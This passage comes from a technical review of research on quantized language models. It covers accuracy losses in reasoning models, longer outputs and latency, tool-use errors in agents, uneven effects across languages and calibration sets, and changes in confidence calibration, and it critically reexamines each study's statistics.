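The formula overstates the harm if the model can correct itself. Reasoning models often check their work, and if both versions correct nine out of ten mistakes, their chances of completing 200 steps without an uncorrected mistake are again 98% and 96%. But checking makes answers longer, and too much of it can lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

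### Losses by model size and difficulty

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven reasoning models. Six are distilled models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, its large reasoning model. The seventh is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

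Three of the five benchmarks were in mathematics: GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and AIME-120, which has 120 problems from an American school competition. The others were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The researchers classed a drop of up to 1 point as lossless, 1 to 3 points as fair, and 3 points or more as risky. The table gives average scores for the best quantization method in each format.

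| Model | BF16 | W8A8, 8-bit cache | W4A16 | W3A16 | W4A4, 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 38.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.7 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.1 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
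| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 |

The abstract calls both W8A8 and W4A16 lossless. The 8-bit results support this, although it is suspicious that all seven scores are above the baseline. Each score is the best of two or three methods, and picking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the result up, so rounding probably didn't improve the models. In W4A16, four of the seven models lost more than 1 point even with the better of two methods, so the format was only "fair" for them by the researchers' own definition.

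Harder problems brought larger losses. The next table shows scores before and after quantization to 3-bit weights with AWQ.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.6 → 65.8 | 84.4 → 48.8 | 21.7 → 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4 → 89.0 | 94.6 → 89.8 | 45.0 → 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.9 → 92.6 | 94.6 → 94.0 | 55.8 → 47.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.1 → 93.5 | 96.0 → 92.0 | 59.2 → 42.5 |
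| QwQ-32B | 96.3 → 95.9 | 96.0 → 95.6 | 73.3 → 58.3 |

This pattern fits the error-accumulation argument, since harder problems need longer solutions. But harder problems are also closer to the limit of what a model can do, where any damage is more likely to show, and the tests can't separate the two explanations. When Liu and colleagues made the models reason for longer, accuracy rose more slowly in the quantized versions than in the originals. The researchers suspect accumulated error but did not test this. The 8-bit copies lost almost no accuracy even on AIME, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument.

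### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues concluded that distilled models withstand quantization better than models trained by reinforcement learning. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120, and the distilled Qwen-32B lost 10. With a 3-bit cache, the losses were 17 and 8 points. They speculate that a distilled model learns general reasoning skills from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning produces specialized behaviour that small disturbances can disrupt.

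The paper's own results don't consistently support this conclusion. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, QwQ lost 0.8 points on AIME, while the distilled model lost 4.2. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, QwQ lost 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the distilled model. The comparison involves only one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways, so it remains unclear whether the training method matters.

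### Longer reasoning and abandoned answers

If a quantized model makes more mistakes but also corrects more of them, its answers should get longer. Liu and colleagues found that answer length changed little under milder quantization but increased with 3-bit weights or 4-bit activations, especially for the smallest model.

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five of the same models, each in up to six quantized versions, for 28 quantized copies in total. The rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in output length was −0.73, so the copies that lost the most accuracy tended to have the largest increases in length.

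The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,156 | |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 82.8% | 6,192 | +20% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 83.0% | 6,321 | +23% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,813 | +32% |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,444 | +355% |

Larger models changed much less. The 14B model with 4-bit GPTQ weights wrote 4% less than its original, averaged over five benchmarks.

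A correlation doesn't show that the extra length causes errors, because damage from quantization might cause both. Lotfi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 sort the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 by type of failure, after adjusting the instructions until GPT-5's labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted a failure as overthinking if the model reached the right answer but didn't give it as the final answer. In one example, the 3-bit AWQ copy correctly worked out that the largest eight-digit binary number is 255, then kept returning to what "eight-digit" meant and never finished.

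The original made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ copy made 265, 139 of them (52%) from overthinking. The 3-bit GPTQ copy made twice as many errors of both kinds as the original, so overthinking still accounted for about 27% of its total. Overthinking therefore explains much of the damage from 3-bit AWQ on this model, but it doesn't explain why quantized models fail in general.

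The researchers then compared the next-token probabilities of the original and the AWQ copy after identical text. KL divergence was highest around words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest around mathematical symbols. It was also much higher where the original was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Dutta and colleagues had similarly found that rounding mostly changed multiple-choice answers with narrow margins.

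To test whether the hesitation was causing errors, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words before the model chose each token. On the 1.5B model, this shortened the reasoning by an average of 12–23%, depending on the strength of the penalty, without lowering average accuracy. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Making the hesitation words more likely lengthened the reasoning by up to 445% and sharply lowered accuracy. In the 3-bit AWQ copy, the penalty cut overthinking errors on MATH-500 from 139 to 58, and total errors from 265 to 194.

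This is good evidence that some of the extra reasoning does harm. But the penalty repairs less of the damage from quantization than those figures suggest, because it also helps the original models. Across all five benchmarks, it raised the 3-bit AWQ copy of the 1.5B model from 29.0 to 35.2 and the original from 48.5 to 50.7, so the gap between them shrank from 19.5 points to 15.5. For QwQ-32B in 3-bit GPTQ, the gap did not shrink. The accuracy gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best of eight penalty strengths for each copy.

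### What 30 problems can show

In *Deployment-ready reasoning with quantized DeepSeek-R1 models*, a blog post from March 2025, Red Hat reported how its own quantized copies of the six R1 distillations compared with the originals. The INT4 (W4A16) copies recovered at least 97% of the original score for models of 7B and above, and about 94% for the 1.5B model. FP8 was close to lossless at every size. INT8 recovered about 99%, except for the 1.5B model, where it recovered 97%.

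These figures broadly agree with those from the other two studies. Lotfi and colleagues tested 4-bit copies of the 1.5B model, which recovered 93% with GPTQ and 95% with AWQ, although on a different set of benchmarks.

Red Hat's averages cover MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model solves about half of them and answers each once, the standard error of its score is about 9 points. Red Hat reduced this noise by collecting 20 answers to every problem. Random variation between answers can then add a standard error of at most about 3 points to the difference between two models on AIME, or 1 point to the difference in their three-test averages. That is still enough to make 97% recovery hard to distinguish from 99%. Collecting more answers to the same problems also doesn't measure how the models would do on a different 30.

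Studies with fewer answers per problem can produce odd results. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) gave each model one attempt at the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and at 100 questions from each of several other benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14B model, fell from 73.3% to 53.3% on AIME when quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, a loss of six problems. The quantized model scored higher than the original on GPQA-Diamond, 69% compared with 55%. The models always chose the most probable token, but even then, identical models can give different long answers.

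Results can also differ between copies made in nearly the same way. Liu et al. and Lotfi et al. both quantized QwQ-32B to 3 bits with GPTQ, calibrating on mathematical reasoning. The average loss was 2.2 points in one study and 6.4 in the other, and more than half of that difference came from AIME.

The choice of calibration set can matter even more. Lian and colleagues quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ. The model averaged 28% accuracy and used about 30,000 tokens of reasoning per answer when calibrated on Wikipedia text, compared with 65% and 12,000 tokens when calibrated on its own mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in the 1.5B distillation. Switching the calibration data from Wikipedia to mathematics raised the 3-bit GPTQ average from 28.3 to 38.1, but the AWQ average only from 32.8 to 34.6. A 3-bit copy calibrated on general text may therefore be much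 worse at reasoning than these studies suggest.

### When longer answers use up the saving

Quantization speeds up each token, but users wait for the whole answer:

time per answer = number of tokens × time per token

If a quantized model produces tokens 1.25 times as fast but needs 25% more of them, it saves no time. Lian and colleagues measured how quantization changed the reasoning length of two Qwen3 models, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. HQQ, in the table, is a quantization method that needs no calibration set.

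| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | Qwen3-30B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | +12% | +49% | +4% | +19% |
| AWQ | +8% | +276% | +14% | +33% |
| HQQ | +6% | +292% | +4% | +60% |
| Plain rounding | +43% | not tested | +43% | not tested |

The two largest increases come mostly from programming tests, where the reasoning became up to eleven times as long.

On BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 in 4 bits. The 4-bit software could produce 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second, but longer answers cancelled the gain. Longer answers can add more delay on a busy server, because they also hold up the requests waiting behind them. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B, making the reasoning 10% longer raised the wait for the slowest tenth of users from at least 1,050 seconds to at least 1,400.

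Standard speed tests don't capture this problem. Red Hat reports that INT4 made single requests to the 70B distillation up to 2.1 times as fast, but it measured this on chat answers of 256 tokens. If the copy's reasoning were 12% longer, it would be about 1.9 times as fast. A good 4-bit copy therefore keeps most of the speed-up on hardware where the speed-up is large, but a small model quantized to 3 bits may well take longer to answer than its original.

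The most extreme case comes from models that keep a fixed-size memory, called a recurrent state, and update it with every token. *STEPQuant* (2026) rounded the recurrent state of a Kimi model uniformly to 4 bits. On AIME, the model then wrote an average of 63,400 tokens, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none of the problems. The paper's own rounding method kept the length close to normal.

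### Coding agents and tool use

An agent works on a task over many turns. It calls tools, such as a program that runs code, and reads the results, which can reveal mistakes the model would have missed on its own.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them test their code before answering. They found no significant loss in any of eight 4-bit copies after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence of parity, because all six copies of the three Qwen2.5-Coder models scored below their originals, and the AWQ copy of the 32B model solved 37 problems instead of 48, counting all three rounds. The 95% interval for that loss is 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

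Models with similar scores also solved problems in different ways. The original 7B model solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it, while its AWQ copy solved 25, all after running code. In a system that can't run code, the copy might do much worse than it did here.

A benchmark that allows many mistakes can also hide damage. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents on τ²-bench, which ends an attempt after ten failed tool calls. On the telecom tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% in BF16 and 65.4% with 4-bit weights. Repeating a run changed the score by more than that, 1.5 points. But the share of the model's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The original had made nearly all of these mistakes too, but less often.

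Jang and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if the benchmark allowed only two failed calls. The gap between the original and the 4-bit copy grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. This is an estimate from existing records, and an agent might act differently under a real limit of two. The gap matters most where a failed call has consequences, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. Tool errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made such errors to begin with, were unaffected. Gemma's telecom errors did not increase with 8-bit weights.

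Quantizing a model to 3 bits can make it worse at using tools even when its reasoning scores barely change. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B with 3-bit GPTQ weights lost only 0.1 points on average across their six reasoning benchmarks. On a test of tool use over several turns, the same model in the same format fell from 55.9% to 47.3%.

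## Quantized models in languages other than English

Most of the tests described so far were in English. The first large study of other languages, *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), came from the AI company Cohere. It compared quantized copies with the originals for four Cohere models: Command R+ (103 billion weights), Command R (35 billion) and two sizes of Aya 23 (35 and 8 billion).

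The Command models were tested with 8-bit weights, with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), and with 4-bit weights made with GPTQ, using a separate scale for each group of weights. The 103B model was also tested in a W8A8 version made with SmoothQuant and a cruder 4-bit version with one scale per column of weights. The Aya models were quantized with the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of bitsandbytes.

The automatic tests for the Command models covered English and nine other languages. They included a translated MMLU, translation to and from English, and a check of whether the model answered in the language the user wanted. The table shows the average change on these tests for the two 4-bit copies of the 103B model, as a percentage of the original's score.

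| Language | One scale per column | One scale per group |
|---|---|---|
| German | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Spanish | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| French | −0.8% | +0.1% |
| Italian | −1.2% | −0.4% |
| Portuguese | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| Arabic | −1.0% | −0.8% |
| Japanese | −1.4% | −0.4% |
| Chinese | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Korean | −2.9% | −0.6% |
| Latin-script average | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Non-Latin-script average | −1.9% | −0.7% |

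The losses of 0.7% and 1.9% in the paper's list of main findings come from the cruder copy. Finer scales cut the gap between the two groups from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. Script is also a poor predictor of how much an individual language loses. Arabic lost less than Italian in the cruder copy, and Portuguese lost the most in the copy with finer scales.

The 35B Command model scored 1.3% higher on average in W8A8, mostly because it more often answered in another language when asked to (68.9% of the time, up from 66.5%). The average also leaves out MGSM, a set of school maths problems available in five of the nine languages. The MGSM score in those languages fell from 49.8 to 47.1, while the English score stayed at 58.5.

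The largest losses at 4 bits were also in maths. The 35B model's score fell from 49.8 to 43.3 in the other languages but only from 58.5 to 57.2 in English. The 103B model, however, lost more in English (3.7 points) than in the other languages (2.0 points).

### One language in an average of 21

An average over many languages can hide a large loss in one of them. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the 4-bit copy of the 8B Aya model averaged 59.3 over 21 languages other than English, down 5.5 points from the original's 64.8. Its Korean score fell by 10.6 points, from 61.7 to 51.1, while its Indonesian score fell by only 2.7. Leaving Korean out would reduce the average loss only slightly, to 5.2 points.

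As with recovery, percentages of a low score can be misleading. The same copy's score on MGSM in Japanese fell by 43.8%, but this was a drop from 12.8 to 7.2, or 14 fewer problems solved out of 250.

### Human raters and automatic scores

Marchisio and colleagues also asked native speakers to compare answers from the 103B model with those from its quantized copies. They used two sets of 150 prompts in each of five languages, one set harder than the other. Raters saw the two answers in random order and said which they preferred. GPT-4 and a reward model (a model that predicts human preferences) judged the same answers, except in English.

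The next table covers the better 4-bit copy on the harder prompts. The last three columns show how often each judge preferred the copy's answer, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Language | Change on automatic tests | Human raters | GPT-4 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | 41.7% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
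| Korean | −0.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% | 42.2% |
| English | −2.0% | 46.3% | | |

(The automatic tests include maths except in Korean, and the English figure leaves out translation.)

The abstract contrasts a 1.7% drop in Japanese on automatic tests with a 16.0% drop according to human raters, and concludes that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage. The 16.0% is the fall in win rate from 50% to 42%, as a share of 50%. It isn't comparable with the 1.7%, because a win rate measures how often raters prefer one model to the other, not how much better they think it is, so a copy that was very slightly worse on every prompt could lose every comparison.

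The samples are also small. With 150 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the French and Japanese results are each about two standard errors below 50%. Marchisio and colleagues made 30 such comparisons, and one or two would probably land that far from 50% by chance. The copy with 8-bit weights scored about the same as the original on the automatic tests, yet its win rate ranged from 44% (Korean, harder prompts) to 56% (Japanese, easier prompts). The researchers do not report how many people rated the answers, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on individual taste.

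Pooling the ratings across all five languages and both sets of prompts gives stronger evidence. The 4-bit copy won about 46% of 1,500 comparisons, nearly three standard errors below 50%. The prompts in different languages were translations of each other, so they were not fully independent, but raters probably did notice a real loss.

But their ratings don't show that the loss was worse outside English. On the harder prompts, the copy won 44.8% of comparisons in the other four languages and 46.3% in English. On the easier prompts, it won 48.0% in the other four and 45.0% in English. The copy also won about as often in both scripts on the harder prompts, with 44.7% in French and Spanish and 44.9% in Japanese and Korean.

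Human ratings are valuable because they cover long, open-ended answers, which the automatic tests mostly don't. But ranking languages by how much they lose from quantization would require about 2,500 comparisons per language to bring the standard error down to 1 point. The two model judges are not a good substitute, since their results differed by 5 to 9 points in Spanish, Japanese and Korean.

### Translation in 55 languages

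*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation between English and 55 other languages and dialects. The five models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Marie and Fujita tested four quantization methods at 4 bits: AWQ, bitsandbytes, AutoRound and K-quantization. They also tested the last two at 2 bits. AutoRound uses a short optimization to decide which way to round each weight. K-quantization is common in GGUF files, a format for running models on personal computers.

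They scored translations with COMET, a neural network that rates translation quality, and reported detailed results for six languages. The table shows the change in COMET points for Llama-3.1-8B with K-quantization, which usually did the least damage.

| Language | 4-bit, from English | 4-bit, into English | 2-bit, from English | 2-bit, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.5 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −1.7 |
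| Japanese | −0.4 | −0.8 | −8.9 | −3.0 |
| Polish | −0.3 | −0.2 | −11.2 | −3.1 |
| Bengali | −1.0 | −4.2 | −29.4 | −2.0 |
| Malayalam | −2.9 | −3.0 | −18.6 | −3.7 |
| Zulu | −1.5 | −0.6 | −10.0 | −10.8 |

At 4 bits, the two largest models rarely lost more than a point. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B with bitsandbytes, which lost 6.2 points when translating from Zulu into English and 4.4 from Bengali. Llama-3.1-8B with AutoRound lost 11.2 points when translating from Bengali. At 2 bits, the 8B models lost far more when translating into Bengali or Malayalam than when translating out of them. The two directions are not strictly comparable, because the test texts were originally in English and their Bengali and Malayalam translations may be easier than ordinary text in those languages.

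One result in the table looks wrong, because Llama-3.1-8B's score for translating Bengali into English fell more at 4 bits than at 2. The difference is much larger on ChrF, a second metric, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The original scored 32.6, the 4-bit copy 18.7 and the 2-bit copy 34.3. The 4-bit copy may often have failed to write English at all. COMET can give high scores to text that isn't a translation, so such a failure might lower its scores only slightly.

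Marie and Fujita warn against averaging translation metrics across languages because the scores have no common scale. A one-point change in COMET may not represent the same change in quality in French as in Zulu, and BLEU and chrF, which count overlap with a reference translation, penalize languages with many word forms. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.3 for English into Zulu at 16 bits and 31.2 at 2 bits. The model probably could not translate into Zulu in either format, but in an average this 3.9-point increase would cancel a real 3.9-point loss in French.

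The objection also applies to part of the Cohere study, whose averages include BLEU scores for translation. Marchisio and colleagues converted each score to a percentage change before averaging, but that doesn't make a 1% change in one language equivalent to a 1% change in another.

### Training data and tokens per sentence

Quantization may harm models more in languages that made up less of their training data. Marchisio and colleagues compared the 103B model's losses from quantization with the amount of text in each language in mC4, a public web collection. The amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in losses between languages with 8-bit weights and 63% with the cruder 4-bit weights. This is only a correlation across nine languages, and mC4 was a stand-in because Cohere had not released its training mixture. The three languages with the least text (Korean, Chinese and Arabic)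 also use non-Latin scripts, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of text or the script explains their losses.

The translation results are consistent with this. Qwen3-8B officially supports Bengali and Llama-3.1-8B does not. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 0.2 to 0.7 points when translating Bengali into English and Llama lost 4.0 to 11.2, depending on the quantization method. But the two models differ in many other ways. Isolating the cause would require training the same model on different amounts of one language, which neither study did.

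Another possible cause is that models split some languages into more tokens, which could increase losses just as longer inputs often do. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest this explanation for Bengali but acknowledge that they did not test it. They also ran no English tests for comparison.

Their results also give the explanation little support. On five Bengali benchmarks, an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B stayed within 0.6 points of its original. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B stayed within 0.7 points on four and lost 2.5 on the fifth. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 31.6 points, but the name of the 8-bit file suggests that it was a separately fine-tuned version of the model, so quantization may not have caused the loss.

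### The language of the calibration set

One possible cause is the use of English calibration sets. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) isolated this factor in *Calibrating Beyond English*. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, changing the language of the calibration set but keeping its total number of tokens the same, and measured perplexity in ten languages, seven of them African.

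With GPTQ, Llama's average perplexity was 21.6 with an English set and 18.1 with a set divided equally among the ten languages. Perplexity in English did not suffer (8.3 and 8.2). With AWQ, the average barely moved, from 14.9 to 14.7. This makes sense because AWQ takes less information from the calibration set than GPTQ does. (The AWQ copies also had lower perplexity than the 16-bit original, at 15.8. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so comparisons with the original are doubtful here.)

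The GPTQ result is clear, but matching the language may not be the main reason for it. A Swahili calibration set raised perplexity in Swahili from 8.7 to 9.6. A set that apparently contained only program code gave an average of 19.3, well below the English set's average, so variety in the text may matter as much as its language. The improvement is also uneven across languages, since Xhosa alone accounts for a third of it.

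The gains in accuracy were small. With the ten-language set instead of the English one, the GPTQ copy of Llama went from 48.9% to 50.2% on a multilingual MMLU and from 65.0% to 65.8% on a test of story endings. It did not improve on a test of logical inference. The standard errors on the first two tests were about 1.1 and 0.6 points, so these gains could be noise.

Marie and Fujita tried the same idea with Bengali, using K-quantized copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows COMET scores.

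| Direction | Original | 4-bit, English set | 4-bit, Bengali set | 2-bit, English set | 2-bit, Bengali set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English into Bengali | 75.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| Bengali into English | 72.4 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 71.5 |

They conclude that a matching set helps only at 2 bits. Their scores support this for translation into Bengali, where the set recovered about a tenth of the loss. For translation into English, the Bengali set helped at 4 bits and slightly hurt at 2, contrary to the paper's text. In their main experiment, the 4-bit copy scored 68.0 when translating from Bengali with a different English set, so the choice of English text mattered more than the switch to Bengali.

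Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized Llama-3.3-70B to roughly 4, 3 and 2 bits with calibration sets in English, Norwegian and Malayalam. They found no significant differences on questions in English or Norwegian after correcting for the number of tests, which suggests that the language of the calibration set mattered little for this model. But they compared the quantized copies with each other, not with the original, so their results can't show that quantization harmed performance equally in both languages, as the title implies.

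The largest gaps between languages come from small models at 3 bits. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) quantized Qwen2.5-3B with GPTQ and an English calibration set. Perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 3.49 times in Korean and 4.37 times in Arabic. Accuracy on a multilingual MMLU fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. Guessing would score 25%, so the quantized model kept 42% of the original's advantage over guessing in English but only 12% in Korean, even though accuracy fell by a similar number of points in both.

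Thomas used no other calibration set, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the gap English text caused. He tried to repair the copies by training a small set of extra weights for each language. In Qwen2.5-3B, this closed an average of 64% of the perplexity gap over eight languages, but only 28% of the accuracy gap. Training and the perplexity tests used text from the same web collections, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from learning that kind of text rather than from undoing the damage.

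## Confidence and calibration after quantization

A quantized model can answer as many questions correctly as its original while its confidence is a less reliable sign of which answers to trust. Confidence calibration, which is unrelated to the calibration set, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. On a multiple-choice question, confidence usually means the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses.

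The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The table shows two invented models that each get 700 of 1,000 questions right.

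| Average confidence in bin | Original: answers | Original: correct | Copy: answers | Copy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 144 (48%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 70% | 300 | 204 (68%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 90% | 400 | 352 (88%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |

The original's ECE is 2 points. The copy's is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 12 points. Suppose a company has a person check every answer with less than 80% confidence. With the original, the person checks 600 answers and 48 mistakes get through unchecked. With the copy, the person checks 300 answers and 140 mistakes get through.

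The company could reduce this risk by choosing a new threshold for the copy. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on the quantized model itself. In its tests at 16, 8 and 4 bits, this kept the error rate within the chosen limit, but the share of questions the models answered without help was more sensitive to quantization.

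A low ECE does not guarantee that a confidence threshold can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 70% confidence to every answer and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but every answer would fall on the same side of any threshold. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

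### Early results with 4-bit GPTQ

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) quantized 13 models to 4 bits with GPTQ: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-7B, five sizes of BLOOM and six of OPT. They tested the models on six sets of questions about common sense, school science, reading comprehension and story endings. The table shows results before and after quantization on one set, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

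| Model | Confidence in chosen answer | Confidence when wrong | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 96.3% → 96.3% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT-6.7B | 96.5% → 96.5% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% → 96.9% | 95.0% → 95.1% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.8% → 96.5% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

The probability of the correct answer fell significantly in all four models. Proskurina and colleagues describe this as a loss of confidence in true labels, but most of the drop is probably due to lower accuracy. When a model puts about 97% on its choice, the correct answer gets nearly 100% if the model picks it and nearly zero if it doesn't. The average probability of the correct answer is therefore close to the model's accuracy, which was 56.9% for the original LLaMA-7B. The models were about as overconfident in their wrong answers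 after quantization as before.

Calibration error tended to rise after quantization. LLaMA-7B's error on HellaSwag was already 37.8 points, and quantization added 4.1. Mistral-7B's error on the easier science questions rose by only 0.8 points, from 7.9. The exceptions were mostly in small models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error fell by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model and by 2.9 for the smallest BLOOM model.

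Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure, which fits the earlier finding that answers with small margins flip most easily. This is partly arithmetic, because with two options, a rounding error that moves a 50% probability to 60% would move a 99% probability only to 99.3%.

### Differences between models and formats

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization did not change calibration in a consistent direction. They quantized five models to 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes and tested them on five tasks, including spotting toxic comments and judging film reviews. At lower precision, calibration error stayed the same or rose in two Qwen2.5 models but tended to fall in Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B's calibration improved consistently at 8 bits, but its results at 4 bits were mixed.

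The overall effect of quantization on calibration has been called "generally minor", although some individual changes were large. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's average confidence on toxic comments fell by 13%, and its accuracy fell by 14%. When confidence and accuracy fall together, calibration error may hardly change even though the model has become worse at the task. Results for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, were more erratic at 8 bits than at 4, which suggests some of the differences are noise.

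In a larger comparison, quantization raised calibration error more often than it lowered it. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine sets of questions. Standard 4-bit methods worsened ECE in 58–67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set, and accuracy in 76–85%, so a copy can lose accuracy and still have a lower ECE than the original.

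At very low precision, small models can lose accuracy without losing confidence. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights, quantized by plain rounding, on multiple-choice questions.

| Bits | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.0% | 48.7% | 18.3 |
| 6 | 67.9% | 51.2% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 68.3% | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| 3 | 76.7% | 25.4% | 51.4 |

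Averaging the model's probabilities over four different orders of the answer options cut the 4-bit model's calibration error from 33.2 points to 8.7 and raised its accuracy to 47.7%. This requires running each question four times. These results come from a tiny model and the crudest rounding method, so they are a poor guide to how a large model would behave with GPTQ or AWQ.

### Does a model still know which subjects it knows?

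A model's confidence may be a better guide to its accuracy in history than in science, and a user might rely on that difference. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether quantization preserves the ranking of subjects by how well confidence tracks accuracy. He gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one in 16 bits and one in Q5_K_M, a K-quantized format of roughly 5 bits. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

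He ranked the subjects once by AUROC and once by M-ratio. The M-ratio, which comes from research on human self-knowledge, compares how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model answers the questions. A value of 1 means that the model's confidence is as informative as its performance allows.

| Subject | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
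|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

The AUROC ranking is the same in both formats, but in the M-ratio ranking arts moves from last place to first. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio columns, although the ranks in his table give −0.2. He attributes the change to the M-ratio's denominator, which is a measure of performance. When that measure is small, as it is here, modest changes in it cause large swings in the ratio.

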